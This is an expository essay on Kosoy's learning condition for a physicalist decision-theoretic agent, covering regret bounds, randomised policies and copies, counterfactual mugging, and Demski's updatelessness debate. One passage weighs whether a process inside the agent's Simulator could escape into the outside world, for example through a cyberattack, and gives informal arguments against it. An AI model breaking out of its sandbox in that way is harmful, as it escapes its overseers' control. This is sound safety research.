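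The definition is also meant to let the agent trust the Simulator. It refers to the complete process, so it covers only a Learner connected to the real Simulator. If it instead fixed the Learner's response to every possible record, the agent would have to consider how its policy affected a copy of the Learner that someone ran separately and fed false reports. Restricting the definition this way serves the same purpose as the computer condition in the fair counterfactual.

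The Controller has to be trustworthy too, or the program the Learner writes might not have its intended effect on the outside world. Kosoy notes that learning alone doesn't require a trustworthy Controller. For the shorter training lengths, the definition also fixes the Learner's own behaviour. Kosoy considers this valid extra information that doesn't interfere with learning.

The second condition covers every outside history, including those with forged actions, which the fair counterfactual excludes. A forged outside history can't disrupt the Learner, because the Learner finishes before the Controller observes anything.

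The change affects an example Kosoy has used to show how physicalist agents differ from fully updateless ones. The agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. Under the fair counterfactual, the policy doesn't apply after the button the agent wouldn't press, so the agent might take both boxes. The newer definition applies the policy after both buttons, which gives the agent a reason to take one box.

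### The learning condition

The new standard compares the metapolicy μ with the best policy at each training length. Let l(τ) be the loss at length τ, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on α. Let μπ be the metapolicy that follows μ at all shorter lengths and π at length τ. For every hypothesis M in the class, μ must satisfy

Σ E_Ξ[l(τ) ‖ μ_τ] ≤ Σ ( min over π of E_Ξ[l(τ) · χ(C^τ_{μπ})] + E_Ξ[χ(E^τ_μ)] · ε(M, N) ),

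where both sums run over all lengths τ below N. E_Ξ is the worst-case expected value under Ξ, and χ of a set is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it.

The left side is the total loss of μ, with an allowance for randomness. The minimum on the right is the lowest loss any policy could achieve at that length if M were known. The regret bound ε(M, N) must approach zero as N grows. For example, suppose the Learner loses 0.5 more than necessary at each of the first 100 lengths and nothing extra after that. Its average regret is then 0.05 for N = 1,000 and 0.0005 for N = 100,000.

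The condition compares policies at one length at a time and ignores their effects on later lengths. Kosoy does this to keep traps out of computational time.

The factor E_Ξ[χ(E^τ_μ)] is the upper probability that the agent exists. A world counts as containing the agent if its manifest facts rule out at least one policy for the Learner. Without this factor, an agent that rarely exists could meet the regret bound even if it learned nothing. If it exists with probability 0.01, even the worst behaviour adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss, so a permitted regret of 0.05 would allow any behaviour. The factor reduces the permitted regret to 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

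Kosoy expects ε to depend on M's complexity and on how much computing time the most informative experiments need according to M. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt, because no experiment can reveal their output.

So far this is only a definition. Kosoy has not yet shown that any particular Learner satisfies it.

### Randomness and copies

The Learner chooses its commands at random because efficient learning often requires sampling. Suppose a plan fails in half of a vast number of scenarios, and the Learner has time to test ten. If it always tests the same ten, the plan may work in all of them, and an infra-Bayesian agent has to assume the worst case. If it picks ten at random, the chance that the plan works in all of them is 1 in 1,024.

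Sampling helps only if the agent can neglect unlikely events, and copies make this difficult. Suppose the Learner gives the Controller a good program with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. The loss is 1 if the harmful program runs anywhere and 0 otherwise. Under the theory, one copy running the harmful program is as bad as all of them running it. If 100 copies choose independently, the chance that at least one runs the harmful program is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

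Kosoy's solution is to let a policy borrow the loss of a similar policy, in exchange for a penalty equal to the distance between them:

E_Ξ[f ‖ μ_τ] = min over π of ( E_Ξ[f · χ(C^τ_{μπ})] + d_TV(π, μ(τ)) ).

Here f is any loss function. To find the distance d_TV between two policies, we take the total variation distance between the training records they produce, for whichever Simulator responses make it largest. In the example, the policy that always supplies the good program has a loss of 0 and is at a distance of 0.01:

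| Copies | Expected loss | Loss with Kosoy's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | More than 0.9999 | 0.01 |

The allowance makes random policies usable, but it can hide real losses. With 1,000 copies, the harmful program almost certainly runs somewhere, yet the loss under the standard is only 0.01.

A predictor that responds to probabilities can cause the same problem. For example, Omega might fill the opaque box only if the agent is certain to take one box. An agent that does so with probability 0.99 then finds the box empty, but the standard treats the agent almost as though the box were full. Kosoy conjectures that this problem disappears if small changes in the agent's probabilities cause at most proportionally small changes in Omega's behaviour, and that the agent's behaviour should then approach what functional decision theory recommends over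 enough rounds.

### Whether ignoring side effects is fair

Experiments on the Simulator have consequences, so leaving them out looks like a departure from updatelessness, as does allowing for randomness. Kosoy defends both with Yudkowsky's principle that a fair problem depends only on what the agent decides.

Yudkowsky was responding to the objection that Omega rewards irrational agents. Kosoy applies the principle to the agent's experiments, which are part of how it reaches a decision. The principle fits the allowance for randomness less well. An Omega that reads the agent's probabilities is responding to the agent's policy, and it isn't obvious that those probabilities are part of how the agent thinks.

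In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski says that proofs that agents will keep their decision theory need a similar assumption. The environment must respond only to the agents' policy, and not to the "rituals of cognition" behind it. Another commenter doubts that this is realistic. A human who programs an AI to take some action probably reasons like other humans, while a superintelligence that decides on the same action a thousand years later probably reasons like other superintelligences, so the two decisions could be correlated with the choices of different agents. Demski replies that such assumptions serve as sanity checks, and hopes that a good theory would still behave sensibly when the assumptions fail.

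A physicalist agent also faces a conflict with its own goals. Its loss function counts computations wherever they run, so a person who suffers inside the Simulator matters as much as one who suffers outside it. That suffering still occurs even if fairness justifies leaving it out of a measure of how well the agent learns.

Kosoy also considers whether the ignored effects could be dangerous, for example if a process inside the Simulator found an unintended way to affect the outside world. Kosoy thinks such a process is unlikely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack, because nothing in the training phase has access to outside observations. During deployment, any danger would come from the program that the Controller runs, and the Learner does account for that program's effects. The agent might also be able to modify itself to be safer, though Kosoy thinks this would probably require a carefully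 designed prior. These arguments are informal, and the first is weaker if the Learner's prior about physics already contains detailed information about computers like its own.

### One coin or many

The learning condition's answer to counterfactual mugging depends on whether Omega reuses its coin. The coin is a binary digit of π, and Omega makes its offer once at each training length. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which came out of a discussion with Demski, had already questioned whether full updatelessness is achievable in muggings of this kind.

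Suppose Omega always uses the same digit, and that digit makes it ask for $100. The Learner can calculate the digit once it has 50 steps of training. If the agent pays at every length, its average regret stays at $100, because an agent that knew the digit would refuse. If it pays at the first 50 lengths and then refuses, its total regret is $5,000, which averages $5 over 1,000 lengths and 5 cents over 100,000. The learning condition therefore requires the agent to eventually stop paying.

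Now suppose Omega uses a new digit each time, one that the Learner can't calculate in the time available. Over 1,000 lengths, Omega asks for $100 about 500 times. The other 500 times, it pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid. An agent that always pays gets about $4,950,000, and one that always refuses gets nothing. The agent now receives the benefits of paying in its own world, so learning and updatelessness lead to the same policy.

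Kosoy expects the agent to pay in this case, and also if Omega changes the digit after every k offers. The result depends on a suitable definition of "new", which Kosoy has not supplied. For example, the opposite of the previous digit shouldn't count as new. Kosoy also leaves for future research the exact conditions under which the agent's behaviour approaches an updateless agent's.

These answers match what Demski wanted from a learning agent. His Eventual Learning condition requires the agent to stop paying when Omega keeps using one coin. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds in a footnote that an agent facing repeated muggings with independent coins should eventually learn to pay. Kosoy says the proposal "arguably" resolves the tension Demski observed between updatelessness and learning.

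If it does, it resolves the tension for mathematics but not for physics. Suppose Omega tosses a physical coin once and returns every week. The Learner writes the Controller's program before the agent sees the result, using a prior that gives each side a probability of 0.5. The program will therefore pay every week, which is what made Demski uneasy. Likewise, a world of lizards who reward agents for updating keeps whatever weight the prior about physics gave it.

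How serious this is depends on the prior. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that worlds that reward a given behaviour may be balanced by others that punish it. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem, but still expected imaginary worlds to outweigh the agent's knowledge of its own world in many situations. Demski has also suggested studying updateless learners by assuming that one possible world's influence on decisions in another eventually ends, which would resemble the usual assumption that there are no traps.

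Demski's discussion with another commenter shows how an updateless agent can fail to learn even what it values. Suppose it is equally likely that the agent should value rainbows or puppies, and that it will see evidence of which is right. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if the agent should value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it should value puppies. The table's middle column assumes that each set of values applies only to the world in which it is correct. The last column assumes that it applies equally to what the agent would do in the other world.

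| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the last column, the agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Kosoy's learning condition doesn't address this problem, because it takes the loss function as given.
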